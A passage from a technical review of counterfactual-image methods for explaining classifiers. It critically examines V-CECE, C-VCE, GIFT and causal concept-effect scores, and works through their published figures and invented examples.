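The list can also be much longer than necessary. Spanos and colleagues acknowledge that some of the edits may be enough to change the label, and in the example, deleting the car alone probably would. On photographs of scenes such as bedrooms, the method of Dervakos and colleagues proposed about 12 edits on average for the network ResNet18. V-CECE changed the label after about 2.5 edits, because it checks the classifier after each one.

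A list of objects can also leave out what matters. V-CECE does not record how objects relate to each other, so a car blocking the lane and a car parked across the street are both labelled "car". If the nearest "move" photograph contains a parked car, the two cars cancel out and the list omits the one blocking the lane. Brake lights and the colour of a traffic light may be missing for the same reason. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), which tests how vision-language models explain their own answers, instructs its editing model to change the attribute closest to the concept rather than replace the whole object. Such edits could turn off the brake lights without removing the car.

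### When people would have changed the label

Spanos and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether classifiers use the same concepts as people. They showed 31 volunteers driving scenes that the classifier had first labelled "stop", followed by the numbered edits. The volunteers marked the step at which they thought the label should change, or "none of the above", and judged whether the picture had serious visual faults. The table also gives the dates of the Claude versions, which were all several generations old by the end of 2026.

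| Classifier | Edits until its label changed | Edits until people would change it | Pictures judged free of faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 5.22 | 2.21 | 59.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 7.35 | 2.27 | 34.2% |
| EfficientNet | 5.96 | 2.66 | 30.2% |
| Swin | 6.31 | 2.25 | 56.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 2.91 | 1.88 | 69.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 2.19 | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 2.50 | 1.37 | 80.0% |
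| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 4.33 | 2.69 | 70.0% |

DenseNet, ConvNeXt and EfficientNet are convolutional networks, which build up their answer from small local patterns. Swin is a vision transformer, a newer design. (The text of the paper twice gives DenseNet's 59.7% as the share of faulty pictures, but the table and the appendix make clear that it is the share without faults.)

In one example, the first edit removed the car blocking the road, and people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed their answer to "move". DenseNet kept answering "stop" until the sixth edit. By then, a pavement and a building had also disappeared, and a halo had formed.

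Spanos and colleagues take this as evidence that the convolutional networks and Swin do not reason with human concepts. In the conference slides for *V-CECE*, they conclude that these networks rely on statistical dependencies and ignore meaning. On the project's website, they give colour and texture as examples and call DenseNet's final picture an adversarial example. The picture doesn't meet Freiesleben's definition, which requires a misclassification. The road is clear, so DenseNet's answer of "move" is correct, though it came late.

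### Other explanations for the gap

People could only choose a step from the sequence they saw, which ended when the classifier's label changed. The step they chose could therefore never come after the classifier's, whatever the classifier had learned. The gap between the two can also be larger in longer sequences. Someone who picked steps at random would, on average, be 2.1 steps earlier than DenseNet but only 0.6 steps earlier than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

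The real gaps were 3.0 and 0.9 steps, larger than these but in nearly the same proportion. Going by the averages, the step people chose lay 29% of the way from the first step to the last for DenseNet and 28% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The size of the gap therefore adds little to the finding that DenseNet needed more edits.

DenseNet may have needed more edits because of the way the program made them. Each edit repaints part of the picture, and Spanos and colleagues report that removing a large object easily leaves visible traces. If a dark, car-shaped smudge remains where the car was, a person knows that the car is supposed to be gone, but DenseNet learned from real dashboard photographs and may still respond to the smudge as a car. In that case, it has something like the concept "car" but is easily misled by poor editing. Every further edit adds traces, which could delay the change in DenseNet's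 output again or cause it by accident.

The researchers' own measurements fit this explanation. For most of the ordinary networks, confidence in the label fell as the edits accumulated, which the researchers attribute to artefacts. The Claude models were less affected. Repainting the same number of regions without changing the objects in them could separate the two explanations. If DenseNet's score moved about as much as before, the repainting would be responsible. Pairs of real photographs taken from the same spot, with and without a car ahead, would be an even better test.

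The classifiers also didn't get the same task. Claude was told that the label depends on whether the car has to stop or move because of its surroundings, and was asked to pay attention to the meaning of each class. DenseNet had to learn the rule from labelled examples. Claude also classified each picture seven times, and the final label was the majority vote, which reduces some of the noise.

The results don't support the idea that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well because it chose the order of the edits, removing whatever it treated as important and then reporting that this made a difference. On the full set of driving scenes, it needed 3.10 edits in the order it had chosen itself, 2.65 in the global order and 2.44 in the combined one. But under all three orders it decided where new objects went and what replaced deleted ones, so its choices about what made a scene plausible influenced every picture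 it judged.

The survey had only 31 volunteers, with no measure of how far they agreed and no margins of error for the averages, so small differences in the table mean little. Spanos and colleagues call the cohort modest and the results early insights. The survey pictures also weren't always typical, since EfficientNet needed almost six edits on them but only about four on the full set.

The strongest evidence against a general conclusion about convolutional networks is the paper's own result for ResNet18, which is also convolutional. On the photographs of bedrooms and other scenes, ResNet18 needed about as few edits as the Claude models.

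| Order of edits | ResNet18 | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 2.53 | 2.06 | 2.68 |
| Global | 2.54 | 2.74 | 2.68 |
| Combined | 2.56 | 2.62 | 2.96 |

Bedrooms usually differ from other rooms in the objects they contain, so a list of objects describes the classes well. But whether a car should stop depends on where the objects are, which V-CECE's lists leave out. The type of scene could explain the results at least as well as the type of network.

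Even among the driving classifiers, the two groups are not clearly separated. On the full set, EfficientNet with the local order changed its label in 98.1% of cases, after 3.76 edits on average. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, the figures were 98.2% and 3.78.

The researchers also calculated how consistently the same concepts appeared in the edits that changed a label. They describe the convolutional networks' edits as sporadic, but DenseNet's top concept had the same importance as Claude 3 Haiku's, 0.23. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 0.37. Common edits included removing roadside vegetation for Haiku and removing poles and streetlights for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These objects normally have little to do with whether a car should stop.

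V-CECE therefore shows that DenseNet often fails to respond when an image editor from 2022 paints over a car, but it doesn't show that the network lacks the concept of a car.

### Concept switches inside a diffusion model

V-CECE passes each concept through several separate programs before the concept appears in the picture. C-VCE, which Oueslati and colleagues published in July 2026, instead puts the concepts inside the diffusion model. As the model removes noise, its network first compresses the noisy picture into an internal summary, h. In C-VCE, a layer at this point estimates the probability of each concept on a fixed list, such as "smiling" or "young". The second half of the network uses h and these probabilities to predict the noise.

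To make a counterfactual, the user overrides the estimates, for example by setting "smiling" from 0 to 1. At every step the model then predicts the noise twice, once with the user's concepts c′ and once with its own estimates, and exaggerates the difference:

ε = (1 + w) ε(c′) − w ε(own estimates)

The researchers mostly used w = 3. If the two predictions for one value are 0.5 and 0.3, the result is 4 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.3 = 1.1, which moves the image much further towards the requested concept than the first prediction alone would. A mask limits the change to the areas that most affect the concept's predicted probability, and the process pulls everything else back towards the original.

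Oueslati and colleagues compared C-VCE with a version of DVCE that works on compressed images. They added smiles to faces from CelebA, a labelled set of face photographs.

| | C-VCE | DVCE on compressed images |
|---|---|---|
| A separate classifier detects the smile | 97.9% | 99.8% |
| Average pixel change | 0.0156 | 0.0227 |
| A face detector no longer finds a face | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Face recognition still matches the person | 94.5% | 95.1% |

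C-VCE changed the pictures less and avoided the glowing teeth that the other method sometimes produced. It was slightly less successful at adding a smile and at preserving the person's identity.

Switching on a concept may not add it to the image when the combination of attributes is uncommon. When the researchers switched on "beard" for women, a separate classifier detected the change in only 1.3% of the pictures, compared with 74.8% for the other method. CelebA contains hardly any women with beards, so C-VCE mostly left their faces unchanged. Oueslati and colleagues present this as an advantage because the pictures remain plausible, but it can be a serious drawback for someone testing a classifier. A user who switched on "beard" and saw no change in a gender classifier's score might conclude that the classifier ignores beards, when the picture did not contain one.

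Switching on "male" had the opposite problem. C-VCE also removed make-up, which is a separate named attribute, but kept long hair because CelebA includes men with long hair. If the classifier's output changed, a user would not know whether the missing make-up was the cause.

The smile experiment also doesn't show how well C-VCE can explain an existing classifier. The researchers added a smile and checked whether a smile detector found it. To learn which concepts an age classifier uses, they would have to add smiles, glasses and other concepts one at a time and measure how the age score changed, and they don't report such a test. The method also still uses an external classifier, which supplies the mask in the overview diagram. The abstract says the method removes the need for a separate classifier that can cope with noisy pictures, and the external one doesn't have to, because it works on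 an estimate of the clean picture.

C-VCE's switches depend on labelled pictures. The model learns to predict the noise and the concepts together, so every training picture needs a label for every concept on the list. Adding "nose ring" would require someone to label the training photographs for nose rings and train the model again. With DiffEx, GPT-4 can add the concept to the outline in a moment, even if the editor can't draw a nose ring.

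## Describing image pairs with language models

DiffEx and C-VCE can only test concepts listed before editing begins. GIFT first produces counterfactual images without specifying any concepts, then uses a vision-language model to describe how each counterfactual differs from its original. A language model then looks for a rule that would explain all the descriptions. The results can therefore include a concept that nobody had thought of, as long as the descriptions mention it.

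### Captioning a change

A change caption is a sentence that describes how the second image of a pair differs from the first, such as "the red metal ball became brown". Models learn to write change captions from many captioned image pairs. *VDiff-Bench* (Wan, Zheng and Chang, 2026) compares the main datasets. Spot-the-Diff has about 13,000 pairs of surveillance images described by online workers, and CLEVR-Change has nearly 80,000 pairs of computer-generated scenes with five types of change. Many general-purpose vision-language models now accept two images at once, so users can ask them for the differences.

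Captioning each image separately and comparing the two texts can miss many real differences and suggest false ones. An ordinary caption mentions only what stands out, so if someone enlarges a cat's pupils, the caption would probably be "a grey cat on a sofa" both before and after. If only the second caption mentions a cushion, the cushion seems to have appeared, even if it was in both pictures. *Leveraging Textual Compositional Reasoning for Robust Change Captioning* (2025) notes that generated text alone often misses fine or ambiguous differences, especially when a scene contains several similar objects or the viewpoint changes. Its method, CORTEX, therefore combines the text with signals from a separate network that detects changes between images.

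### Missed, false and vague descriptions

Models still make mistakes when given both images. Wan and colleagues tested 11 vision-language models on 1,756 multiple-choice questions about pairs of similar images. Each question offers the true difference, two plausible but false ones, and "no difference", which is always wrong. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

| Model | Correct overall | Correct on added noise | Correct on texture | Correct on objects appearing or disappearing | Chose "no difference" | Chose a false difference |
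|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.6 | 100 | 87.6 | 75.1 | 1.6 | 8.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.2 | 100 | 83.1 | 73.6 | 3.4 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4 | 100 | 83.1 | 61.7 | 5.2 | 10.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 67.3 | 5.3 | 15.3 | 68.7 | 21.8 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 58.0 | 45.3 | 8.5 | 53.2 | 24.8 | 17.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-Qwen2-7B | 35.8 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 32.8 | 43.1 | 21.1 |

The weaker models mostly missed changes, while the stronger ones were more likely to choose a false description. For a method like GIFT, a false description may do more harm, because it counts as evidence for the wrong rule, while a missed change only leaves a gap in one caption. Every pair contained a real difference, so the test didn't measure how often models invent one between identical images.

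Most of the texture questions show a face before and after a program smoothed its skin. ACE makes similar edits when it changes a face from "old" to "young", so a weak captioner could easily miss the part of the edit that changed the label.

The scores on questions about objects that appear or disappear should be read with some caution. A baseline that used only the capital letters and punctuation in the answers, without the images, got 61.2% of these questions right, and GPT-5.4 did barely better.

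Writing a description is harder than choosing one. *VLM-SubtleBench* (Kim, Lee and Park, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on both tasks. On the multiple-choice questions, the best model, GPT-5-thinking, scored 77.8%, while people scored 95.5% on a sample. When the models described the differences in their own words, a second language model judged only 43% of GPT-5-thinking's captions correct, and 25% of GPT-4o's.

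These two models scored almost the same (0.57 and 0.54) on a more traditional measure, the similarity between a caption and a human-written one. Such scores can be high even when a caption is vague or wrong. For example, "the ball changed from red to brown" and "the ball changed from brown to red" contain the same words but would support opposite conclusions about the classifier.

The size of a change also matters. In simple scenes of coloured shapes, GPT-4o needed a brightness change of about 25% to answer more than 70% of the questions correctly, and at 5% it did no better than guessing. It almost always identified a missing shape among four or fewer, but its accuracy fell below 60% with more than 32. This is a problem for counterfactual images, because the better they meet the proximity criterion, the harder they may be to caption.

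Pixel differences can help somewhat. Kim, Lee and Park gave GPT-5 a third image, produced by subtracting one picture from the other. This left its overall score almost unchanged but raised its score for missing or added objects from 75.4% to 78.0%. Drawing boxes around the largest groups of changed pixels raised that score to 86.5%, but lowered the score for differences in image quality, which are spread over the whole picture. The boxes would probably suit RCSB, which keeps every pixel outside one region identical, better than OCTET, whose edits change pixels throughout the scene.

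Special training seems to help more. *MinCU* (Mu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used an image editor to make image pairs with a single change of object, attribute, number or position. A model had to describe the change, name the object and draw boxes around it, and an answer counted only if all three were good enough. A small version of Qwen3-VL scored 13 out of 100 before training and 73 after training on about 8,000 pairs. The score rose to 83 when the model named the object and then gave its rough position on a ten-by-ten grid before writing the description.

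Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43 and GPT-5.4 only 20 without such training. GPT-5.4's descriptions matched the reference texts about as closely as other models' did, so badly placed boxes probably explain much of its low score. The training and test pairs came from the same image editor, so the gain may be smaller for counterfactuals from a different generator, although Mu and colleagues report that the trained model also works on real pairs.

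These tests don't cover the newest models. Kimi K3, one of the most recent (July 2026), did slightly worse than its predecessor K2.5 on VDiff-Bench, so newer models are not always better at this task.

### From counterfactual pairs to candidate rules

GIFT works with different models for different kinds of image. In the first stage, Zablocki and colleagues used OCTET to make about 100 counterfactual pairs for each classifier of synthetic scenes and about 150 for the driving classifier. OCTET's GAN also generated the original synthetic scenes, so it didn't have to reconstruct them first.

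In the second stage, a model captioned each image pair. For synthetic scenes, this was CLIP4IDC, a captioner built on CLIP and trained on CLEVR-Change. For photographs, it was Pixtral-12B, a general-purpose vision-language model from 2024. The researchers prompted Pixtral to list the differences, one per line, without guessing or including what the images had in common, and gave it one example they had written. For each pair, the captioner received only the two images, so it had no information about the classifier.

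A language model carries out the third stage without access to the images. Its prompt contains all the captions, each with the direction in which the label changed, and identifies the classes only as 0 and 1. In one driving pair, for example, the label went from 0 to 1, and the caption described a taxi appearing in the leftmost lane and other cars in the rightmost. The prompt includes a warning that the captions are noisy and sometimes contradictory, and an instruction to find factors that recur across many of them and are observable in an image. The model produces a list of candidate rules, which GIFT's fourth stage tests on edited images.

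### How pooling removes ambiguity

The red metal ball that turned brown was compatible with eight rules, and separating them took further edits chosen for the purpose. GIFT doesn't choose its edits this way, but different counterfactuals can do the same job if they vary enough. Here is an invented set of three captions for a classifier that gives label 1 to scenes with a red metal object:

| Caption | Label | Rules still possible |
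|---|---|---|
| The red metal ball became brown | 1 to 0 | All eight |
| The red metal cube disappeared | 1 to 0 | Label 1 needs a red object, or a red metal object |
| The red metal cylinder became rubber | 1 to 0 | Label 1 needs a red metal object |

The second caption eliminates every rule about brown objects, because none appeared, and every rule about balls, because only a cube disappeared. In the third pair, the cylinder is still red, so a red object is not enough.

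The number of pairs matters less than their variety. A thousand pairs in which a red metal ball turns brown would not rule out any of the eight rules. The language model also receives only edits that changed the label. If turning a rubber cube red did not change the label, that would rule out "red object", but no caption would describe that edit.

Pooling also reduces noise, because the captions come with the direction of the label change. Suppose the generator brightens or darkens a car's dashboard at random. With three pairs, there is a 25% chance that the brighter dashboard goes with the same label every time. With ten pairs, the chance is about 0.2%. If the captioner wrongly reports a brighter dashboard in every pair, the error appears for label changes in both directions, which also suggests that the reported change is irrelevant. Pooling can't remove an error that depends on the direction,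 such as a shadow that the generator adds whenever it adds a car.

Zablocki and colleagues found that three image pairs, and occasionally two, were enough for the language model to propose the right rule for synthetic scenes. The driving classifier required at least 20 pairs because Pixtral's captions were longer and contained more errors, including descriptions of changes that were not in the images.

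### Twelve classifiers with hidden rules

For the synthetic scenes, the researchers trained two types of network on each of six rules, such as "contains a cyan object" or "contains a yellow rubber object", which gave 12 classifiers. All of them were at least 96% accurate, so the hidden rule described their behavior well. GPT-4 received the captions and proposed between one and six rules for each classifier. Its proposals included the true rule for 11 of the 12, and that rule ranked first in all 11 cases after the tests in the fourth stage. For the remaining classifier, the red metal one mentioned earlier, GPT-4 never combined the two properties.

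This is a strong result, but the conditions were favourable. CLIP4IDC had learned to caption exactly this kind of scene, and its captions contained few errors. But its training data included no changes of shape or size, so it couldn't describe them, and the researchers left out rules that depend on either. If a classifier's rule had depended on balls, the counterfactuals might well have shown balls turning into cubes, but the captions would not have included that change.

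GPT-4 also proposed rules that were too specific. Its lists included "small yellow rubber sphere" for a classifier that detected yellow rubber objects, and "cyan cube" for one that detected cyan objects. Such rules are easy to believe because adding a cyan cube does change the label. Someone would also have to add a cyan ball to find out that the shape doesn't matter.

### Finding the left lane

The driving classifier, the one with the deliberate bias, often outputs "can't turn right" when there are vehicles on the left. GIFT ended with three main explanations for that output: "dense traffic", with a causal score of 51%, "dense traffic in left lane" (45%), and dense traffic close to the car (27%).

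Zablocki and colleagues count this as finding the bias, which seems fair, since the left lane is in the list and a developer could investigate it. But someone who read only the top result would find a sensible reason not to turn right. Adding dense traffic to a street usually puts cars in the left lane too, so the bias may account for part of the higher score.

The word "dense" is also doubtful. The captions in the paper mention single vehicles, such as the taxi, and the researchers had built the bias around the presence of vehicles, not their number. The language model probably generalised from many captions about cars to "traffic". A developer who took the phrase literally might test the classifier only on congested roads and miss that one car on the left can be enough.

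The researchers contrast this result with the user study on the same classifier, in which 65% of the participants who saw counterfactuals found the bias. This comparison favors GIFT, because the participants had only 16 pairs, while GIFT needed 20, and they had to write the word "left" without help. For GIFT, researchers who knew about the bias checked whether it was on the list. A fairer test would give the list to people who don't know about the bias and ask whether anything looks wrong.

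Pixtral's prompt may also have helped produce the left-lane result. It includes an example description of a randomly chosen driving image and its counterfactual, and the first line is about a car blocking a left lane that had been clear. Another line, about the dashboard becoming brighter, appears word for word in one of the captions printed in the paper. Pixtral may have copied that line, or the dashboard may really have become brighter in that pair. Copying alone would not produce the left-lane result, because the left-lane line would then appear for label changes in both directions. But the example could have led Pixtral to describe lanes it would otherwise have left out. Repeating the experiment with an example that doesn't mention the left lane would show how much this mattered.

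### Leaving out the pairs

Zablocki and colleagues also tested the method without change captions. They had Florence-2, another vision-language model, caption each original and counterfactual image separately, then gave the language model these captions, sorted by the classifier's label. For the synthetic scenes, the true rule appeared for only 4 of the 12 classifiers. All four looked for either purple objects or metal objects, and none of the rules that combined a colour with a material appeared.

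For the driving classifier, the language model listed differences in road markings, parked cars, buildings, lighting and time of day, but not in the left lane. One caption printed in the paper mentions several cars on the left side of the road, but apparently nothing set this detail apart from the many others. The list also included higher traffic density in class 1, but the paper is inconsistent about whether class 1 means the car can or can't turn right.

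The researchers conclude that comparing the two images of a pair is crucial. The experiment supports this, but it changed several things at once. Because the prompt sorted the captions by label, the language model could not tell which original belonged to which counterfactual, so it could not have compared them however detailed the captions were. The captions also came from a different model, with no example about a left lane. Keeping each pair of captions together would show how much of the loss comes from describing the images separately and how much from mixing up the pairs.

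In a second test, the researchers gave the language model no images or captions. They told it only that a classifier predicts whether a vehicle can turn right, and asked which biases the classifier might have. Qwen 2.5 listed 15, including the weather, bicycle lanes, the day of the week and the driver's age. Several of these would be hard or impossible to see in a dashboard picture, and none was about vehicles on the left.

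This shows that the counterfactuals supplied something the language model would not have guessed in one attempt. But a language model's list of 500 suggestions might well include cars in the left lane, and a program could test them all, though this would take considerable computation. The advantage of counterfactuals is that they narrow the search with evidence from the classifier itself.

### What the models expect to find

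A captioner can also report what is usually true instead of what is in the picture. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this with ordinary images and altered versions that break a familiar pattern, such as a bird with the wrong number of wings. GPT-5 answered 78.3% of questions correctly for the ordinary images and 46.7% for the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. The prompts reminded the models of the usual pattern before asking about the image, which made the test harder than ordinary captioning. Showing both images together helped in some cases but did not reliably prevent errors.

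This weakness matters for explaining classifiers because counterfactual images often contain unusual combinations of features. If an edit widens only one of a cat's pupils, a captioner may well write that both became larger. The caption would then omit the asymmetry, which might be what changed the classifier's output.

Models sometimes fail to report a visual detail even though they have encoded it. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) reconstructed altered images from the internal representations of three vision-language models. The reconstructions preserved the objects, their outlines and the unusual attribute, so this information had reached the last layer, but the models failed to use it in their answers. Fine texture was poorly reconstructed. A better prompt or further training might therefore help models report an extra wing, but perhaps help less with slightly smoother skin.

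Expectations can also influence how the language model summarises the captions. GIFT's prompt hides the class names, but captions that repeatedly mention wrinkles and grey hair make it easy to guess that a classifier is about age. The language model might then keep the wrinkles and discard a recurring background change as noise, even though developers need to know about unexpected background effects. This did not always happen, since the list for GIFT's face classifier included "detailed background". Scrambling the captions, for instance by replacing "wrinkles" with an invented word, would show how much the summary depends on what the language model already associates with age.

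### Agents that revise their guesses

Newer systems let a language model run its own experiments. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), an agent called SAIA receives a classifier and a concept such as "vase". It proposes attributes that might affect the classifier's score, designs experiments to test them, and revises its explanation when the results don't fit. In one case, it hypothesized that a score depended on a corporate setting. When some images without that setting scored high and some with it scored low, it tested other explanations.

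SAIA starts from the language model's own ideas, as did the test in which Qwen 2.5 missed the left lane, but SAIA can learn from failed guesses. Zablocki and colleagues tried something similar by returning GIFT's test scores to the language model, but found the first results unsatisfactory. They used language models from 2023 and 2024, so the method is worth trying again with newer ones. An agent could also start with GIFT's captions, so that it has evidence from the classifier before its first guess.

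*UNBOX* (2026) needs only the classifier's output probabilities. It repeatedly refines a text prompt for generating images, so that the classifier assigns the images to a chosen class with higher confidence. The words that raise this confidence most are used to describe what the classifier responds to. For a daisy classifier, they suggested that it responded more to background vegetation than to the shape of the flower.

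UNBOX looks for images that the classifier scores highly rather than comparing an image with its counterfactual. A successful prompt may therefore contain many words that have no effect, and someone would have to remove words one at a time to find out which ones matter. The paper also suggests that low similarity scores for some descriptions may reflect a real bias in the classifier rather than a fault in the method, but a wrong description could also get a low score.

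## Testing whether a named concept affects the classifier

The rules that GIFT's language model draws from the change captions can sound sensible but be wrong, because the captioner may have reported a change that never happened or the generator may have added one that had no effect on the label. In its fourth stage, GIFT tests each rule on the classifier. It first measures whether the named concept tends to occur in pictures with a particular label. It then adds the concept to some pictures, removes it from others, and counts how many labels change, which often gives a different result from the first measurement.

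### Correlation without an effect

In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) use bicycles to show how a concept can correlate with a classifier's output but barely affect it. Suppose cars and bicycles often appear together in the training photographs. The classifier may still learn to recognise bicycles without using the cars, in which case editing out the cars hardly changes its output. But photographs with cars get higher "bicycle" scores on average, because more of them contain bicycles, so a method based on correlation would wrongly give "car" as an explanation.

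They define the causal concept effect as

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(I) is the classifier's output for image I, and E is the average over many images. do(C = 1) means adding the concept to the image and changing nothing else, and do(C = 0) means removing it. The definition assumes that one concept can change by itself, which fails when concepts exclude each other, as dark and sunny do in a street scene.

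Goyal and colleagues compared this measure with correlation on small networks they trained to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green, and a program could switch the colour of any bar exactly. The table gives three values: the effect of colour on the output, the raw difference in average output between red and green bars, and the TCAV score, which is the share of pictures in which a step towards "red" would raise the output.

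| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | Causal effect | Plain difference | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the network ignores colour, but the plain difference is still about 0.2 because 60% of the red bars are horizontal, compared with 40% of the green ones. The network learned to ignore colour even when 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red, yet the TCAV score was 1. The researchers think the correlation between colour and orientation caused this error. The score also doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a negligible sensitivity in every picture would give a score of 1.

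*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same mistake could happen in a hospital. Staff put small markers on chest X-rays to show left and right, and at one hospital a certain marker may appear more often on X-rays of patients with pneumonia. A classifier's pneumonia predictions on those X-rays would then correlate with the marker, even if adding or removing it didn't change the predictions.

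They used pictures of simple shapes to test how serious this is. One feature usually appeared with one label in the training pictures but with the opposite label in the pictures used for the audit. A correlational method got the direction of that feature's effect right in only 18% of cases. Their own method, which follows the model's gradients along concept directions, got it right in 92%. However, they excluded concepts of position, such as left and right, on which the gradient method had failed in an earlier test.

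### Three scores for ten faces

GIFT's correlation score divides the mutual information between concept c and label y by the entropy of the concept:

DI(c, y) = I(c; y) / H(c)

The entropy H(c) measures the uncertainty about whether a picture contains the concept, and I(c; y) is the part of that uncertainty that knowing the label removes. The score runs from 0 to 100% and has no sign, so a concept associated with "young" can score as high as one associated with "old". Zablocki and colleagues used a vision-language model, MiniCPM, to determine which pictures contain the concept.

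In an invented example, a classifier labels ten faces "old" or "young", and the concept being tested is "glasses". An editing program removes the glasses from the four faces that have them and adds glasses to the other six.

| Faces | Glasses at first | Label before | Label after the edit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | old | young | +1 |
| 2, 3 | yes | old | old | 0 |
| 4 | yes | young | young | 0 |
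| 5, 6 | no | young | old | +1 |
| 7, 8 | no | young | young | 0 |
| 9 | no | old | young | −1 |
| 10 | no | old | old | 0 |

The correlation score uses only the labels before the edit. Four faces in ten have glasses, so H(c) is 0.971 bits. The mutual information is the sum of p(c, y) log₂[p(c, y) / (p(c) p(y))] over the four combinations of glasses and label, which gives 0.1755 − 0.1000 − 0.1170 + 0.1660 = 0.1245 bits. The score is 0.1245 / 0.971, or 12.8%.

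With "old" counted as 1 and "young" as 0, each face's contribution, shown in the last column, is its label with glasses minus its label without glasses. Face 9 contributes −1 because adding glasses changed its label from "old" to "young", perhaps by hiding wrinkles. The causal concept effect is the average contribution, (3 − 1) / 10, or 20%.

GIFT's third score is the probability of necessary and sufficient cause, or PNS. For the class "old", it is the share of faces that the classifier labels "old" with glasses and "young" without them. Faces 1, 5 and 6 meet this condition, so the PNS is 30%. For the class "young", the condition is reversed. Only face 9 meets it, so the PNS is 10%.

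The last two scores are closely related. Each face contributes +1, 0 or −1 to the causal effect. The faces with +1 are exactly those that the PNS for "old" counts, and the faces with −1 are those that the PNS for "young" counts. It follows that

CaCE = PNS(old) − PNS(young)

or 20% = 30% − 10%. A causal effect near zero can therefore mean that the concept does nothing, or that it pushes many pictures in one direction and equally many in the other. If the causal effect and the PNS for one class are almost equal, the concept works in one direction only.

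The example also shows that screening concepts by correlation before testing them with edits can miss concepts that affect the classifier. For faces and driving scenes, Zablocki and colleagues edited pictures only for concepts with a correlation score of at least 15%. That cutoff would have excluded "glasses", which scored 12.8%, and they would have missed its 20% effect.

### What makes a face "old"

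For a real classifier of this kind, GIFT's language model proposed 27 concepts. Six passed the correlation threshold, and the researchers tested them on 100 faces labelled "old" and 100 labelled "young". They then combined some of the concepts by hand.

| Concept | Causal effect | PNS for "old" | Correlation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receding hairline | 2.0% | 5.0% | 29.9% |
| Neck wrinkles | 3.0% | 3.5% | 28.1% |
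| Wrinkles on forehead | 6.5% | 7.0% | 26.4% |
| Wrinkles around eyes | 6.5% | 7.0% | 20.7% |
| Glasses | 11.5% | 16.0% | 16.5% |
| Drooping eyelids | 2.5% | 4.0% | 15.4% |
| Hairline and forehead wrinkles | 8.2% | 8.2% | 47.8% |
| Glasses and hairline | 24.6% | 25.4% | 61.4% |
| Glasses and wrinkles on forehead and around eyes | 26.8% | 28.9% | 65.6% |

Among the single concepts, "receding hairline" had the highest correlation and the smallest effect, with 10 of the 200 faces changing in the expected direction and 6 in the opposite one. "Glasses" had nearly the lowest correlation and the largest effect, with 32 faces changing as expected and 9 the other way. Zablocki and colleagues suspect a bias in the training data, where glasses are more common among people labelled old. "Grey hair", one of the most obvious signs of age, had a correlation score of only 12.3%, so they did not test its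 effect.

They conclude that the classifier is robust and does not rely too heavily on any single attribute. They may be right, but the ranking could also reflect which edits the editor makes well. Glasses are a separate object that a program can paint on in one step. A convincing receding hairline requires repainting the forehead and hair together, and if the result looks like an odd haircut, we shouldn't expect the label to change.

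The higher scores for combinations are plausible too, because labels change only at a threshold. If glasses raise the logit for "old" by 1.2 and a receding hairline raises it by 1.0, neither alone changes the label of a face that starts at −2, but together they do. Averaging the changes in the logit as well as the changes in label would show the effect of each concept separately.

However, the combined scores probably exaggerate the improvement. The single scores are all multiples of 0.5%, as expected with 200 faces, but 24.6% and 25.4% are not. Given rounding and the gap between them, these two scores require a total of roughly 115 to 140 faces, probably because faces with only one of the two attributes were left out of both the group with the combination and the group without it. If so, adding or removing glasses and hairline together changed about 30 to 35 faces in the expected direction,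 compared with 32 for glasses alone. Testing glasses alone on the smaller set of faces would show how much the hairline adds.

### A rule in two halves

In the synthetic scenes, GIFT failed only on the classifier of red metal objects. This failure shows how the scores behave when a rule is incomplete. The researchers added the last rule in the table by hand.

| Rule | Causal effect | PNS | Correlation score |
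|---|---|---|---|
| Red object | 42.9% | 43.9% | 46.8% |
| Metal object | 11.6% | 13.6% | 3.6% |
| Red metal object | 61.6% | 61.6% | 65.5% |

Both partial rules have some effect because they overlap with the true one. Removing every red object also removes any red metal object, so the label changes. Adding a red object changes the label only if the editor makes it metal. Edits to "metal object" change the label in the same way but less often, presumably because a new metal object can have any of several colours.

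Zablocki and colleagues point out that the causal effect and the PNS differed by at most half a percentage point for every true rule and every rule that was too specific. The gap was larger for the two halves here, so a larger gap can be a sign that something is missing. It is a weak sign, though, because a gap of one point is about two pictures in 200.

Separating additions from removals would give a clearer warning. The PNS is a weighted sum of a necessity score, based on the removals, and a sufficiency score, based on the additions. The researchers define both scores but report only the sum. In the example with ten faces, one of the three "old" faces with glasses became "young" without them, and two of the four "young" faces without glasses became "old" with them. A rule that leaves out a condition, such as "red object", should do well on removals and badly on additions. A rule with an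 unnecessary condition, such as "cyan cube" for a classifier of cyan objects, should do the reverse, because removing the cubes leaves any cyan balls in place.

### Why true rules can score 24%

None of the true rules had an effect close to 100%, even though the classifiers of synthetic scenes followed their hidden rules almost perfectly.

| True rule | Causal effect, ResNet | Causal effect, vision transformer |
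|---|---|---|
| Purple object | 71.2% | 70.2% |
| Cyan object | 62.2% | 63.1% |
| Yellow rubber object | 67.2% | 71.7% |
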